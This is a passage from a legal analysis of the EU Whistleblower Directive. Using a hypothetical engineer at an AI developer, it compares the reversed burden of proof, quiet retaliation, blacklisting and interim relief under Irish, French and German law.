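Employers also worry that the rule will shield poor performers. Since a reporter's motive does not affect her protection, an engineer who expects a bad review could look for a breach to report before the review. She would still need reasonable grounds to believe the breach was real, and the company could defend itself with performance records from before the report. The worry is most serious for a young company that has grown quickly and kept few records, because it may be unable to prove that it had a fair reason for its decision.

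Article 21(5) sets no time limit on the presumption either. A manager who gives the engineer a poor rating three years after her report may still have to justify it in court. This burdens managers, but a time limit would encourage some to delay retaliation until it expired. NEIWA lists the limits that some states place on protection as a problem.

A company's simplest defence may be that the manager who dismissed the engineer did not know she had reported, since Article 16 requires whoever receives a report to keep the reporting person's identity confidential. This defence fits the wording of Article 21(5) badly, because ignorance is not a justification. If the manager dismissed her on a whim without knowing about the report, the company would pass the recital's test, because the report could not have prompted the decision, but it would fail the article's. A court would probably let the company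 win, since the Directive bans retaliation, not arbitrary decisions in general. But the company would first have to prove that nobody had told the manager, which is difficult if people had been guessing about the source in a chat channel.

### National scores and the wording behind them

The Government Accountability Project found the reversed burden of proof satisfactory in only a third of the member states. Only one of its 20 standards had a lower average score.

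| Score | Member states |
|---|---|
| Full marks (9) | Belgium, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Greece, Hungary, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovenia, Spain |
| Half marks (4) | Czech Republic, Denmark, Italy, Poland |
| No marks (14) | Austria, Croatia, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Sweden |

A country's overall ranking does not predict its score on this standard. Romania shares first place overall but scores zero on it, while Hungary is in the lower half of the table but gets full marks.

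No marks does not mean that the whistleblower has to prove everything. The French, German and Irish statutes all shift the burden to the employer in some form:

- **France:** the employee presents facts that suggest she made a protected report. The employer must then prove that its decision was duly justified.
- **Germany:** the employee suffers a disadvantage connected with her work and claims that her report was the reason. The law presumes that she is right unless the employer proves either that it had sufficiently justified grounds or that the disadvantage was not based on the report.
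- **Ireland:** the Protected Disclosures Act treats penalisation, its word for retaliation, as the result of the disclosure unless the employer proves that it was duly justified. Dismissals of employees mostly fall under a separate law.

The French and Irish tests are close to Article 21(5) itself. The study measures states against the stricter phrase in recital 93 and treats "justified reasons" as a weaker test that defeats the Directive's purpose, so a state could copy the article faithfully and still score badly. This probably explains much of the French and Irish result, and it helps explain why so many states fell short on a rule that seemed to leave them little choice. The study calls the Directive a "global pacesetter" on this standard, but that description depends on reading the article together with the recital.

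Germany's score is easier to defend. Its law lets the employer choose between the two tests, so a company with a decent reason for a dismissal can use the first without having to deny that the report influenced it. Still, the German rule is far better for an employee than the ordinary burden of proof, which the study's scoring does not reflect.

Other laws can also weaken the rule. NEIWA reports that courts apply the reversed burden unevenly and that the Directive will struggle to meet its aims unless states amend their older laws. It has asked the European Commission and national institutions to make sure courts apply the rule consistently.

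### How courts have ruled

There are no figures on how often whistleblowers win with the reversed burden. Under Article 27, member states must send statistics on reports, investigations and recovered money if they hold them centrally, but they need not send any on retaliation claims. Transparency International's *All European countries failing to effectively protect whistleblowers* (2026) found that states also fail to collect and publish data on cases and their outcomes. The Whistleblowing International Network attributes low success rates worldwide to the difficulty of proving causation, but the study it cites dates from 2021, before most states had transposed the Directive.

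The Czech judgments at least show what employers argue and which arguments work. The whistleblower who won his case headed the country's rail and transport access regulator. He had written to the European Commission about a possible breach of EU law in a transfer of railway land. He then won the competition for another term, but the government withdrew the proposal to appoint him, officially because of a plan to merge his agency's work into the competition authority.

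The courts did not accept this. According to *NSS posuzoval případ whistleblowera a rozhodl v jeho prospěch*, the Nejvyšší správní soud's press release on the judgment, they found that the letter was a report under the Directive and that it had caused the withdrawal. He had no right to the job, but he was entitled to a transparent procedure based on objective criteria. The press release does not mention the presumption, so it is unclear how much the reversed burden contributed to the finding of causation. The case is still useful to the engineer because the courts treated a letter to the Commission as a report and a plausible reorganisation as an insufficient excuse.

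Another reorganisation did succeed as a defence. An official had reported on 21 November 2023, and the next day the government approved a restructuring that affected his department. The timing suggested retaliation, but the justice ministry had sent out the plan on 16 October and it had not changed since. As the court recalled in its judgment on the drug regulator, retaliation has to come after a report. The dates on the ministry's documents decided the case, and they could do the same for any company that had planned a dismissal before the report.

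The auditor's case suggests that the recital's test is not always harder for employers. The ministry could not prove a good reason for dismissing him, so it would have struggled to show duly justified grounds. It had a better chance of showing there was no link, since he was one of three people on the audit and did not lead it, and the work continued normally after he left.

These cases all involve public bodies in one country, and three of the four whistleblowers lost. None of the three lost because the employer had met its burden of justification. The drug regulator's head reported too late, the auditor never made what counts as a report, and in the third case the restructuring plan was older than the report. Anyone relying on Article 21(5) should therefore expect the company to challenge the report and its date before it defends the reasons for its actions.

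### The engineer's dismissal in Dublin, Paris and Munich

The engineer can prove the first step in all three cities with her acknowledgement from month 21 and her dismissal letter from month 24.

The company will probably rely on the poor rating from month 22. But the rating also came after the report, so the court will presume that it too was retaliation, and the company must justify the rating before using it to justify anything else. The same applies to her removal from her project in month 23. Evidence from before month 21, such as a written warning or a budget that already cut her post, would help the company much more. If her earlier reviews were good and the company has no other evidence, she should win in all three countries.

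The deadlines and the manager's message make the case harder, and here the three laws differ.

In Dublin, the Irish presumption covers the rating and her removal from the project. The dismissal falls under the Unfair Dismissals Act, which requires the employer to show substantial grounds for dismissing an employee with her length of service. The act's special protection for whistleblowers applies if the dismissal resulted "wholly or mainly" from the disclosure. The company would say that the missed deadlines were the main reason and her report at most a minor one. She would answer that the tribunal must read the act in line with the Directive, which does not require a report to be the main reason. The words "wholly or mainly" make it hard for the tribunal to read the act that way.

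If she works in Paris, French law is better for her in two ways. The judge can order whatever inquiries he thinks useful before deciding, which could uncover the manager's message. She can also argue from the law's history. Before the 2022 reform, the French Labour Code required an employer to justify its decision by objective factors unrelated to the report, which is close to recital 93. The reform replaced this with "duly justified". Article 25(2) of the Directive forbids states to use transposition as a reason to lower existing protection, so she could ask the court to read the new words as strictly as the old ones. The company would then have to show that its decision was unrelated to her report, despite the message.

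In Munich, she has to claim that she was dismissed because of her report, as she would anyway. The company would then choose the easier of its two defences, that three missed deadlines were sufficient grounds. The message would still help her, because it suggests that the company did not act on the deadlines alone. The company's treatment of other engineers could also show whether it normally considered three missed deadlines sufficient. But because the statute joins the two defences with "or", a judge would find it hard to demand proof that the report played no part.

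The presumption adds less to her dismissal claim in Munich than it seems to. German law already requires companies with more than ten employees to justify dismissing anyone who has worked there for over six months, and to prove the facts they rely on. French law requires a real and serious reason for a dismissal after the trial period. The presumption makes a bigger difference to the poor rating and the lost project, because a manager does not normally have to prove his reasons for such decisions in court.

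The reversed burden would also matter more if she were new to the job. If she had reported in her second month and been dismissed in her third, ordinary dismissal law would have required little or no justification, because of the trial period in Paris or the six-month waiting period in Munich. The Czech court accepted in the drug regulator's case that even a dismissal during probation can be retaliation, and that judges must examine the question once the employee raises it. An AI developer that dismisses a new engineer after she reports may therefore have to prove a reason that it would not otherwise have had to give.

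## Sidelining, poor reviews and blacklisting

The engineer's poor rating and the loss of her project are harder to challenge in court than her dismissal. Article 19 bans these measures too, but the reversed burden of proof helps her only once she has established that she suffered a detriment. A dismissal is clearly a detriment, but a company may well dispute that a smaller share of its computing power is one.

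### Quiet measures at an AI developer

Researchers at AI developers depend on resources that Article 19 does not mention, such as computing power and access to unreleased models. However, its list of prohibited forms of retaliation is open-ended, and most ways a manager could retaliate resemble something on it.

| Measure | Nearest entries in Article 19 | Useful comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Removal from a model launch | Transfer of duties | Who else left the launch team, and who took over her work |
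| Less computing power | Disadvantageous or unfair treatment | Her earlier allocations, and the cuts other teams took |
| Lost access to models | Transfer of duties; unfair treatment | Whether colleagues in the same role kept their access |
| Blocked publication | Harm to reputation; unfair treatment | How the company treated similar papers |
| Smaller yearly share grant | Financial loss; lower pay | Grants to colleagues with the same grade and rating |

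Some of these measures are never announced. A manager who drops an engineer from a launch may just stop inviting her to the meetings, so she first has to prove that she was removed. Her calendar and last task list can show this.

The outcome of a case can depend on whether the court compares a whistleblower's treatment with her own past or with that of her colleagues, and the Directive does not say which to use. Suppose a safety researcher's monthly allocation falls from 10,000 hours on AI chips to 4,000 after she reports. She has lost 60 per cent of her earlier allocation, but if the company cut every research team by 60 per cent to train a new model, she is no worse off than her colleagues. If the court uses her own past, she only has to produce the two figures, and the company has to prove the general cut. If it uses her colleagues, she has to prove how they fared, from records that only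 the company holds.

Comparing the whistleblower's treatment with how she was treated before fits Article 21(5) better, because she must show a detriment and the company must justify it. A cut that affected everyone is a justification, so it would make little sense to require her to disprove it first.

That baseline does not work for a promotion she never had. She instead needs a promise, promotion criteria that she met, or colleagues with similar records who were promoted. Article 19 requires "legitimate expectations" when a worker complains that a temporary contract was not made permanent, but it has no such condition for promotions. She should therefore not need a promise, though the word "withholding" implies that she had a realistic chance of promotion.

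Many technology companies give staff a new share grant each year, and they may set its size in euros. A grant of €160,000 is 800 units at a price of €200 but only 400 at €400, so an employee whose yearly grant halves in units after she reports may have lost nothing. In France, she would not have to argue about whether a smaller grant can be retaliation, because the Labour Code expressly mentions share distributions, assignments and performance assessments.

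The Directive's definition of retaliation covers acts that "may cause" detriment, but the presumption of retaliation helps only a person who has "suffered" one. A paper that has spent two months in the company's internal review may still appear. Until the delay harms the author, for example by making her miss a conference deadline, she might have to prove the reviewer's motive herself. A poor rating does not raise this problem, because Article 19 lists a negative performance assessment as a form of retaliation.

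Cutting off access to models is the form of retaliation that companies can most easily justify. Once a developer learns that an engineer has passed a release record to the authorities, its security staff will want to tighten access. The company can defend removing access for everyone who doesn't need the files. If it removes only the engineer's access because she reported, it can hardly call her a security risk, since under Article 21(2) a protected report does not count as a breach of any secrecy rule.

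### What whistleblowers told VoiceGuard

VoiceGuard's *Needs Analysis* of March 2026 contains detailed accounts of quiet retaliation under the new national laws. Five of the 16 whistleblowers in this EU-funded study came from Luxembourg, four from the Czech Republic, two each from Bulgaria, Greece and Spain, and one from Romania. A total of 32 professionals took part in focus groups in the other five countries, but the project could not assemble a group in Luxembourg. Most of the whistleblowers' reports came from the public sector, and many concerned public money. The study therefore illustrates how employers retaliate, but it does not show how often AI developers do so.

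One whistleblower said that colleagues "ran away so as not to damage their position". Another returned to work and had to do menial tasks alone in poor conditions. A third lost access to email and other systems, and believed the aim was to prevent further documentation of the wrongdoing. One obtained recordings of superiors discussing how to "crush" them. Several qualified people applied for new jobs and were repeatedly rejected. According to the professionals, an organisation's first reaction is often to find out who reported and discredit that person.

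The professionals also described a cycle in which bullying damages an employee's memory and concentration, she makes mistakes, and the employer then cites the mistakes as proof of incompetence. AI developers could create a similar cycle without any bullying. If a company cuts a researcher's computing power, she runs fewer experiments, and her manager can truthfully say at the next review that she has produced less. If she challenges only the review, the company can defend it with accurate figures. Objecting in writing when the company makes the cut would help her show later why her results fell.

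Article 19 names harassment and ostracism as forms of retaliation, and the Government Accountability Project puts the member states' compliance with a comprehensive ban on retaliation at 90.7 per cent. VoiceGuard is therefore only partly right to conclude that subtle retaliation falls into a "legislative void" because employment law concentrates on overt acts such as dismissal. The law is weaker on proof and remedies. The focus groups reported, for instance, that courts often award nothing for the psychological harm.

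Colleagues may ostracise the engineer, for example by no longer eating lunch with her, without the company deciding that they should. Recital 87 extends the protection to retaliation that an employer "encouraged or tolerated", including by colleagues. The company cannot order people to be friendly, but it can invite her to team meetings again. A written complaint would help her, because the company could otherwise deny having tolerated the ostracism by saying it did not know about it.

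The answers from Luxembourg were much more positive than those from other countries. In a questionnaire that accompanied the interviews, four of the five people in Luxembourg said their organisation had handled the report professionally, and three felt protected from retaliation. Of the eight who answered elsewhere, only one agreed with each statement. All five in Luxembourg saw their report lead to concrete changes, compared with two of the eight elsewhere.

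VoiceGuard takes this as evidence that effective protection is possible and that failures elsewhere come from local culture. The Luxembourg statute probably doesn't explain the result, since the Government Accountability Project gave it no marks for the burden of proof or the waiver ban. A simpler explanation is that employers who accept a report and act on it have less reason to punish the person who made it. Across all countries, four of the seven people who saw changes felt protected, and nobody else did.

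The numbers are too small to show whether Luxembourg differs from the other countries on protection. If it did not, chance alone would still produce a gap this large in its favour about one time in eight. The partner organisations also recruited participants through their own networks, which may attract different kinds of cases in each country.

### The poor rating and the lost project

Suppose the engineer's employer rates staff from 1 to 5 every six months. She received a 4 in months 10 and 16, and a 2 in month 22, one month after her report. In month 23 her manager moved her from testing the company's next model to maintaining an internal dashboard, at the same salary.

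| Evidence | Rating in month 22 | Move in month 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Her own record | Two ratings of 4 and written feedback from before the report | Documents that describe her role on the project |
| Colleagues' treatment | Ratings of people with similar results | How often the company moves people in the middle of a project |
| Dates | When the manager entered the score, and any changes to it | When someone first proposed the move |
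| Who knew | Who saw the authority's questions and discussed their source | Whether any of those people suggested the move |

Her earlier ratings make the 2 look odd, but ratings can fall for good reasons, so the entry's edit history would be more useful to the court. If the manager first entered a 4 and, two days after the authority asked the company about the release record, changed it to a 2, he will struggle to attribute the change to her work in the previous six months. If he entered the 2 before she reported, her claim over the rating fails.

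At large technology companies, managers often compare and adjust their ratings in a calibration meeting. The company may say that a whistleblower's score was lowered in this meeting and that her manager had no part in the decision. She would want to know who attended, what they said about her, and whether they lowered anyone else's score by two points.

The company will probably call the move a sideways step. Article 19 lists "transfer of duties" separately from a pay cut, so an unchanged salary does not defeat her claim. She still needs to show that the new job is worse. She can point out that she no longer works with unreleased models, that her name will not appear on the published test results, and that dashboard work will not impress another developer. The company would have a good defence if she had asked for a quieter job in month 18.

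Her manager may also say that he knew nothing about the report, but in a small team he may have worked it out himself. Italian trade unions told the European Economic and Social Committee (2026) that people in small workplaces can quickly infer who reported, and Danish civil-society groups said that anonymity is difficult to maintain in smaller organisations. If only six people could open the release folder, a question from the authority about that folder would narrow the possible reporters to those six. Article 16 protects any information from which someone could deduce her identity, but the authority may be unable to investigate without asking precise questions. If it has to reveal her name for legal reasons, it must normally tell her first, so she would have a date from which the company knew who she was.

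### Getting the evidence

The Directive makes the company prove its reasons, but it doesn't give the engineer a right to see the company's documents. The engineer has to use other laws to get them.

A whistleblower who still works at the developer can keep her own reviews and a dated diary. Copying her colleagues' ratings is riskier, because the immunity in Article 21(3) covers information that she reports, and the ratings are evidence for her lawsuit rather than information on the breach. French courts accept documents that an employee came across in her job if she strictly needs them to defend her rights against her employer, but other courts may not.

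The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her a cheaper way to get evidence. Under Article 15 she can ask the company for a copy of her personal data, and it normally has one month to reply, or up to three if the request is complex. In a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the Court of Justice held that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, her manager's comments on her work are her personal data. She could ask for every version of the month 22 review, the notes of the calibration meeting that concern her, and messages that mention her by name between months 21 and 24.

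A dismissed engineer who asks for her records does not have to explain why she wants them. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that a dental patient could demand his records even though he wanted them to make a claim against the dentist. In November 2025, however, the European Commission proposed letting companies refuse requests from people who abuse the right for purposes other than data protection. Her former employer would probably accuse her of such abuse.

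A whistleblower who makes an access request will learn little about her colleagues' ratings, because the company can black out information about other people. It may also withhold trade secrets and advice from its lawyers. A manager named in a report could use the same right to look for its author, and Recital 84 lets member states restrict his access to prevent that.

The engineer needs a court to get her colleagues' ratings. In Paris, a judge can order a company to hand over evidence before a lawsuit begins if the applicant has a legitimate reason. In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld an order that gave a woman the payslips of eight male colleagues so she could prove unequal pay, and the engineer could ask for ratings or share grants in the same way. In Dublin, the official who decides her case at the Workplace Relations Commission can require witnesses to attend and bring documents. German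 judges can order a party to produce a particular document that one side has relied on, but they do not allow general searches through the other side's files. An employee in Munich can also inspect her personnel file, but it is unlikely to contain the manager's chat messages.

If the company cannot produce its calibration notes, the result depends on which baseline the court uses. A court that compares the employee's rating with her own past ratings would presume that the fall from 4 to 2 was retaliation, and the missing notes would hurt the company's defence. If the court first required her to prove how her colleagues fared, the missing notes would weaken her case instead.

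An employee in Paris could also bring a claim for psychological harassment, which under French law covers repeated acts that damage her working conditions and could compromise her career. The judge has to consider all the acts together, so the employee could combine the rating, the move and the missing invitations in one claim. This suits quiet retaliation, where each act may look trivial on its own.

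Court rulings on a downgraded review would help her more than these general rules, but the four Czech cases described earlier all concerned the loss of a post. Transparency International's *EU Whistleblower Protection* describes a Czech official named Benýšek who was sidelined after he reported alleged misconduct by his superior, a deputy justice minister. This is a campaign group's account, and it does not show how a court would treat sidelining.

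### A bad reference by phone

After her dismissal the engineer applies to another developer. She passes every interview, and the recruiter tells her to expect an offer. He then phones her old manager, who says she is "not a team player", and she gets no offer.

The Directive defines blacklisting narrowly, as blacklisting "on the basis of a sector or industry-wide informal or formal agreement" (Article 19(l)). The agreement need not be written, but one unfavourable conversation is not an agreement between companies, and two companies are not normally a sector. A pact among three or four leading AI developers is a closer case. A whistleblower who tests the most capable models could argue that those developers make up her whole sector, while the companies would point to the many smaller firms that employ machine-learning engineers.

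Other entries in Article 19 cover the phone call better. The manager gave a negative employment reference, harmed her reputation and cost her income. The article bans all three, and it does not require the reference to be in writing. Telling the recruiter truthfully that she had gone to the regulator would not have helped him either, because Article 16 protects her identity as the source.

The Court of Justice dealt with a similar problem under sex discrimination law in *Coote v Granada Hospitality* (1998). A woman had brought a discrimination claim against her employer, which refused to give an employment agency a reference for her after she left. The Court held that states must protect workers against such reprisals even after the job has ended, because fear of them might stop people from bringing claims. The Directive expressly covers people who report after their job has ended, so the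 engineer's position is at least as strong.

German law gives employees a right to a written reference, and a company that grades a departing employee below average must justify the grade if she challenges it in court. But a manager can still give a less favourable account by phone.

### Suing a company she never worked for

A whistleblower can most easily sue her old employer, which is liable for what its manager said about her. That claim would not cover a recruiter at another company who phoned nobody, read about her in the press and rejected her because he did not want a whistleblower on the staff. Because he gave no reference and made no agreement, she would have to sue a company that never employed her and rely on the entry for "disadvantageous or unfair treatment" in the Directive's list of retaliation.

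A company that rejects a whistleblower's job application would argue that the Directive does not apply to it. Retaliation has to occur in a "work-related context", which Article 5(9) defines as the work through which a person learned of the breach and within which she could suffer retaliation. On that argument, the context is her old job. Recital 87 likewise mentions employers, customers and organisations with which she has contact through her work, but not unconnected companies to which she later applies.

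Her argument is stronger, though. The ban on blacklisting would be almost pointless if it bound only the old employer, because a blacklist works only if other companies turn the person away. Recital 39 mentions blacklisting as a risk for people whose jobs have ended. Article 21(5) places the burden of proof on "the person who has taken the detrimental measure", not on the employer.

National law gives her some support:

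- In Ireland, anyone who causes a person detriment because of a protected disclosure can face a civil claim for damages, and the detriment can concern prospective employment.
- The French Labour Code forbids excluding a person from a recruitment process because she reported.
- In Germany, whoever caused the retaliation owes damages, but the statute expressly rules out any right to the job itself or to a promotion.

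Courts will be wary of applying the presumption to every rejection. A developer might turn down 400 applicants for one post, and it would be odd to make it justify only its rejection of the known whistleblower. A judge is more likely to accept that the whistleblower suffered a detriment if the company withdrew an offer or broke off the process after the final interview. She may not learn much about the successful candidate. In *Meister*, a 2012 discrimination case, the Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant has no right to know whether the employer hired someone else. It added that a court may consider a complete refusal to give information when deciding whether to presume discrimination, and the engineer could ask for the same approach.

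The GDPR may help her more against the company that rejected her than against her old employer. If a company holds data about her that it got from someone else, Article 15 entitles her to any available information on the source. The recruiter's notes, if he took any, might read "spoke to former manager, concerns about loyalty". She should ask quickly, because companies often delete rejected applicants' files after a few months.

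### Why a small industry makes it worse

The figures on people who left Google DeepMind suggested that three developers could shut her out of most of her job market without a formal pact. The recruiters and researchers who might witness phone calls between the developers expect to work for the same few companies, so they have good reason to keep quiet.

With so few employers, an engineer also cannot prove a pattern of blacklisting by counting rejections. If each developer makes an offer to one in five of the people it interviews, about half of the candidates who interview at three developers would be rejected by all three by chance. Only about one candidate in 800 would be rejected by 30 employers in a row by chance, which a judge might well find suspicious, but the engineer will never have 30 leading developers to apply to.

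### How the Commission proved a hiring pact

On 2 June 2025 the European Commission fined two food delivery companies, Delivery Hero and Glovo, for a cartel that included promises not to recruit each other's employees. It was the first time the Commission had punished such a "no-poach" agreement. According to Elvinger Hoss' *Antitrust risk of no-poach arrangements and minority shareholdings*, Delivery Hero's fine was about €223 million and Glovo's about €106 million. The companies had also exchanged secret business information and divided up national markets, so the fines do not show how large the penalty for a no-poach agreement alone would be.

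The European Commission proved two separate hiring agreements. When Delivery Hero bought a minority stake in Glovo in July 2018, the shareholders' agreements contained written clauses that in practice stopped each company from hiring the other's key staff. The *Summary of Commission Decision of 2 June 2025* (European Commission, 2025) notes that these clauses had no time limit and applied across the European Economic Area.

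The other agreement was informal. Hengeler Mueller's *From Food Delivery under Full Scrutiny* explains that Glovo tried to recruit a senior manager from Delivery Hero in October 2018. Delivery Hero then suggested that neither company actively recruit the other's staff at any level, and Glovo agreed. The Commission found internal messages showing that both groups quickly put this into practice.

The European Commission gathered this evidence, so no individual worker had to find it. It acted on information from several sources, which Reed Smith (2025) identifies as national authorities and the Commission's own whistleblowing tool. Its inspectors arrived unannounced at the companies' offices in Berlin and Barcelona in mid-2022 and again in November 2023. Hengeler Mueller notes that the first raids concerned market sharing, and that the Commission seems to have added the hiring agreements to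 the case only in 2023.

A secret hiring agreement can be easier to prove than it sounds, because many recruiters have to know about it to follow it. A blacklist of one engineer is harder to prove, because only two or three people need to know about it and they may never write it down. Unlike the Commission, she cannot search a company's offices for evidence. The Commission also treated the no-poach agreements as harmful by their nature, so it did not have to show that they had hurt anyone, whereas she has to prove her own loss.

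The Delivery Hero case is still relevant to AI developers, some of which also have financial links. Google, which owns DeepMind, has invested in Anthropic. The Commission accepts that a minority stake in a competitor is lawful in itself, and nobody has documented a hiring agreement between the two companies. A no-poach agreement would not be retaliation, because it applies to staff whether or not they have reported anything. But the messages inspectors collect when investigating such an agreement might include a remark about a particular whistleblower.

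Even a successful investigation would not pay the engineer anything, because fines do not go to workers. Both food delivery companies settled in return for a 10 per cent reduction in their fines. Greenberg Traurig's *European Commission Fines Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 Million* explains that settlement decisions contain less detail, which makes it harder for workers to sue for damages. It is also unclear whether an agreement to shun one engineer would restrict competition enough to interest the Commission.

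The Directive would protect a job applicant who reported an agreement between employers not to hire her. It covers breaches of EU competition law, and Article 4(3) protects applicants who learn of a breach during recruitment. If a recruiter tells her that his company has "an understanding" with her old employer, she can report the remark to a competition authority, and the Directive would then protect her as a whistleblower against the recruiter's company as well.

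## Interim relief while a case is pending

The engineer's lawsuit could take 18 months, and other AI developers may not hire her in the meantime. If she had kept her job, she would have earned €225,000 in salary over that period, and six more quarterly instalments of her share grant would have vested, a total of 1,200 units worth €240,000 at €200 each. Even if a court eventually awards her all of this, she has to pay her rent until then. If the company offers her €200,000 after six months to drop the case, she may have to accept because she has run out of money.

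Interim relief, a temporary order that holds until the case ends, is meant to prevent this.

### What the Directive requires

Article 21(6) leaves the details of interim relief to member states, but recital 96 explains its purpose. An interim order can stop ongoing retaliation, such as harassment, and prevent a dismissal that would be hard to reverse years later and could ruin the whistleblower financially.

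Under the recital, interim remedies that national law already provides should also be available to whistleblowers. On a narrow reading, a state complies if whistleblowers can use the same urgent procedures as everyone else, even if those procedures rarely help a dismissed employee. On a wider reading, the state must offer an order that could prevent the harm the recital describes. The narrow reading fits the words better, but the wider one fits the recital's concern about financial ruin.

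The Court of Justice set a minimum in *Factortame* (1990), holding that a national court must set aside a national rule if that rule is the only thing preventing it from granting interim relief to protect EU rights. This would help a whistleblower whose national law ruled out interim orders altogether, but it would help much less if the law allowed them and the judge thought her case was too weak or not urgent.

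NEIWA calls the lack of effective interim measures a "major gap". Some of its members want Article 21(6) to list specific precautionary measures, and want courts or authorities to have the power to suspend retaliation. They point out that a whistleblower has no protection between the retaliation and the first judge's decision.

In the Government Accountability Project's comparison, 13 member states get full marks for interim relief, four get half marks and ten get none.

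| Score | Member states |
|---|---|
| Full marks (13) | Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Malta, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| Half marks (4) | Czech Republic, France, Lithuania, Spain |
| No marks (10) | Austria, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Hungary, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Portugal |

Judges in countries with no marks may still be able to grant temporary orders. German and Dutch courts, for example, both grant urgent injunctions under their general procedural law. The scores also conflict with one of the study's annexes, which lists ten countries where interim relief is missing or limited. That list includes Slovakia and Sweden, which have full marks, but leaves out Luxembourg and the Netherlands, which have none. The scores are therefore only a rough guide to what a judge in a given country would do.

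Two of the countries with full marks go further than the Directive requires. In Latvia, whistleblowers are entitled to temporary protection, which does not depend on a judge's discretion. In Bulgaria, the authority that receives reports can certify that a person is a protected whistleblower, which suspends the alleged retaliation until an inspection or court case ends.

### Ireland

In Dublin the engineer has 21 days from her dismissal to apply to the Circuit Court, which handles mid-level civil cases. Under the Law Reform Commission's text of the Protected Disclosures Act, she must first give the company written notice, and the court must decide as soon as practicable. She has to show that there are likely to be substantial grounds for arguing that the company dismissed her wholly or mainly because of her report, which is easier than proving the claim itself.

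If she succeeds, the judge asks the company whether it will give her back her old job or offer her another on terms no worse. The company can refuse both, but the judge must then order that her contract continue for the purposes of pay, "any other benefit derived from the employment", pension and seniority. The order runs from the date of her dismissal until the claim is decided or settled. If the company offers her a different job and she turns it down, she gets the same order only if the judge finds her refusal reasonable.

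An employee who is still negotiating an exit agreement could miss Ireland's 21-day limit. OpenAI's holding-company papers gave departing employees 60 days to sign, so someone who bargained for all 60 days before applying would be more than five weeks late. The court can allow a late application, but in *Cullen v Kilternan Cemetery Park* it refused because the employee had not shown a "good reason" for the delay, according to the law firm William Fry.

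The presumption of retaliation might also not apply to the engineer's case at this stage. The Irish presumption for measures short of dismissal covers proceedings under the Workplace Relations Act, whereas interim applications go to the Circuit Court. She could argue that Article 21(5) of the Directive covers any proceedings "before a court" about a detriment. Even if the judge rejects that argument, three detriments within three months of a report are good initial evidence of retaliation.

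Irish judges have not asked for much evidence before granting interim relief. McCann FitzGerald's *Whistleblower's Legislation* reports that the first recorded application, in 2015, failed. The first successful one came from two employees whom Lifeline Ambulance Service had made redundant in June 2016. A&L Goodbody's *And the whistle is finally blown* reports that the court could not yet find that whistleblowing was the main reason for their dismissal, but still ordered the company to pay legal costs and the employees' salaries until the hearing.

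A case against AlienVault, a cybersecurity company, is closer to the engineer's because a foreign technology company ran the Irish office. Catherine Kelly complained to the head office in Texas about sewage problems and about people being locked in toilets for three hours, and the company dismissed her by phone. It argued that it had decided to dismiss her a few days before she complained. A&L Goodbody's *Another injunction under the whistleblowing legislation* reports that the judge found she had a "stateable case" and barred the company from dismissing her or stopping her pay until a full hearing. The firm calls this kind of injunction a financially attractive option for employees because the threshold is relatively low.

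New staff can also apply for interim relief. In *Breban v Catch Security Systems*, a security engineer emailed his employer in May about fire safety at a client's premises. The company dismissed him in July, while he was on probation, and blamed complaints about his performance, according to Legal Island's *Breban v Catch Security Systems [2025]*. The High Court granted him interim relief.

The judgment may also help people who test AI models for outside firms, because it dealt with the Irish exclusion for wrongdoing that it is a worker's or employer's job to detect. Lawyers at RDJ say the court interpreted this exclusion narrowly, but warn that urgent applications like the one in this case are expensive (Law Society of Ireland, *RDJ seeing rise in 'whistleblower' claims*).

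Since 1 January 2023, employees have also been able to apply for interim relief over retaliation short of dismissal. Under section 12(7A), in the Law Reform Commission's text, the 21 days to apply run from the last instance of retaliation. The section does not list the orders a judge can make, which leaves room for unusual ones. In February 2025, a Dublin judge who had heard only the employee's side ordered the Sims fertility clinics to reinstate their group clinical director, who said they had put him on gardening leave (paid leave away from work) because of his disclosures. The Irish Times' *Judge directs immediate reinstatement of group clinical director of Sims fertility clinics* (2025) called the order unprecedented.

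An Irish interim order typically lasts until the Workplace Relations Commission decides the underlying claim, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Big jump in claims under whistleblowing act*. An employee who loses there and appeals may therefore be without pay during the appeal.

The statistics that Article 27 asks member states to provide do not cover interim relief, so it is hard to tell how often whistleblowers seek or get it. Employees succeeded in five of the seven Irish cases that lawyers and journalists describe in these sources, but this is not a reliable success rate because successful and unusual applications attract more attention.

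### France

In Paris the engineer could bring urgent proceedings (*référé*) before the labour court. The judge can order whatever is necessary to end a "manifestly unlawful" situation, even if the company seriously disputes the claim. The engineer has no 21-day deadline, although she normally has only 12 months to challenge the dismissal itself. The judge can order the company to take her back and set a penalty for each day it delays. The order takes effect at once, even if the company appeals, and lasts until the labour court decides the main case.

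Employers nearly always deny that they dismissed someone because of a report, so the motive hardly looks manifest. The Cour de cassation addressed this problem in ruling no. 21-24.271 of 1 February 2023. An employee had reported suspected corruption to her corporate group's ethics committee and later lost her job. The appeal court refused her relief in urgent proceedings because the link between her report and her dismissal was not manifest.

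The Cour de cassation annulled that decision. It held that the urgent-proceedings judge must consider whether the evidence allows a presumption that the employee made a protected report. If it does, the judge must check whether the employer has proved that the dismissal rested on objective grounds unrelated to the report. The employer therefore has to justify the dismissal at the start of the dispute as well as at trial. The case arose under the wording that applied before the 2022 reform, so employers may now find a dismissal easier to justify.

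Under the ruling, the authority's acknowledgement of the engineer's report and her dismissal letter would probably be enough to make the company produce its evidence of poor performance within weeks. If the company had no such evidence from before her report, she could be back at work long before the trial.

A whistleblower who challenges retaliation can also ask for money without being reinstated. The 2022 act lets her request advances for legal costs and living expenses, as it does when her company sues her. For legal costs, the judge considers the likely cost of the case and the finances of both sides. The judge must rule quickly and can decide at any point that she may keep the money permanently.

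These advances depend on her circumstances, so they may be much lower than her salary. The company would argue that she does not need help with rent because she has vested units worth €320,000. She could answer that the company is private and she cannot sell her shares to pay rent until it allows her to.

### Germany

The German Whistleblower Protection Act has no interim procedure of its own, so an engineer in Munich would use the general rules on injunctions. She has to make a credible case, usually with a sworn statement, that she has a right to what she is asking for and cannot wait for the judgment. The rules set no fixed deadline for applying, but a judge may treat a delay of several weeks as proof that the matter is not urgent.

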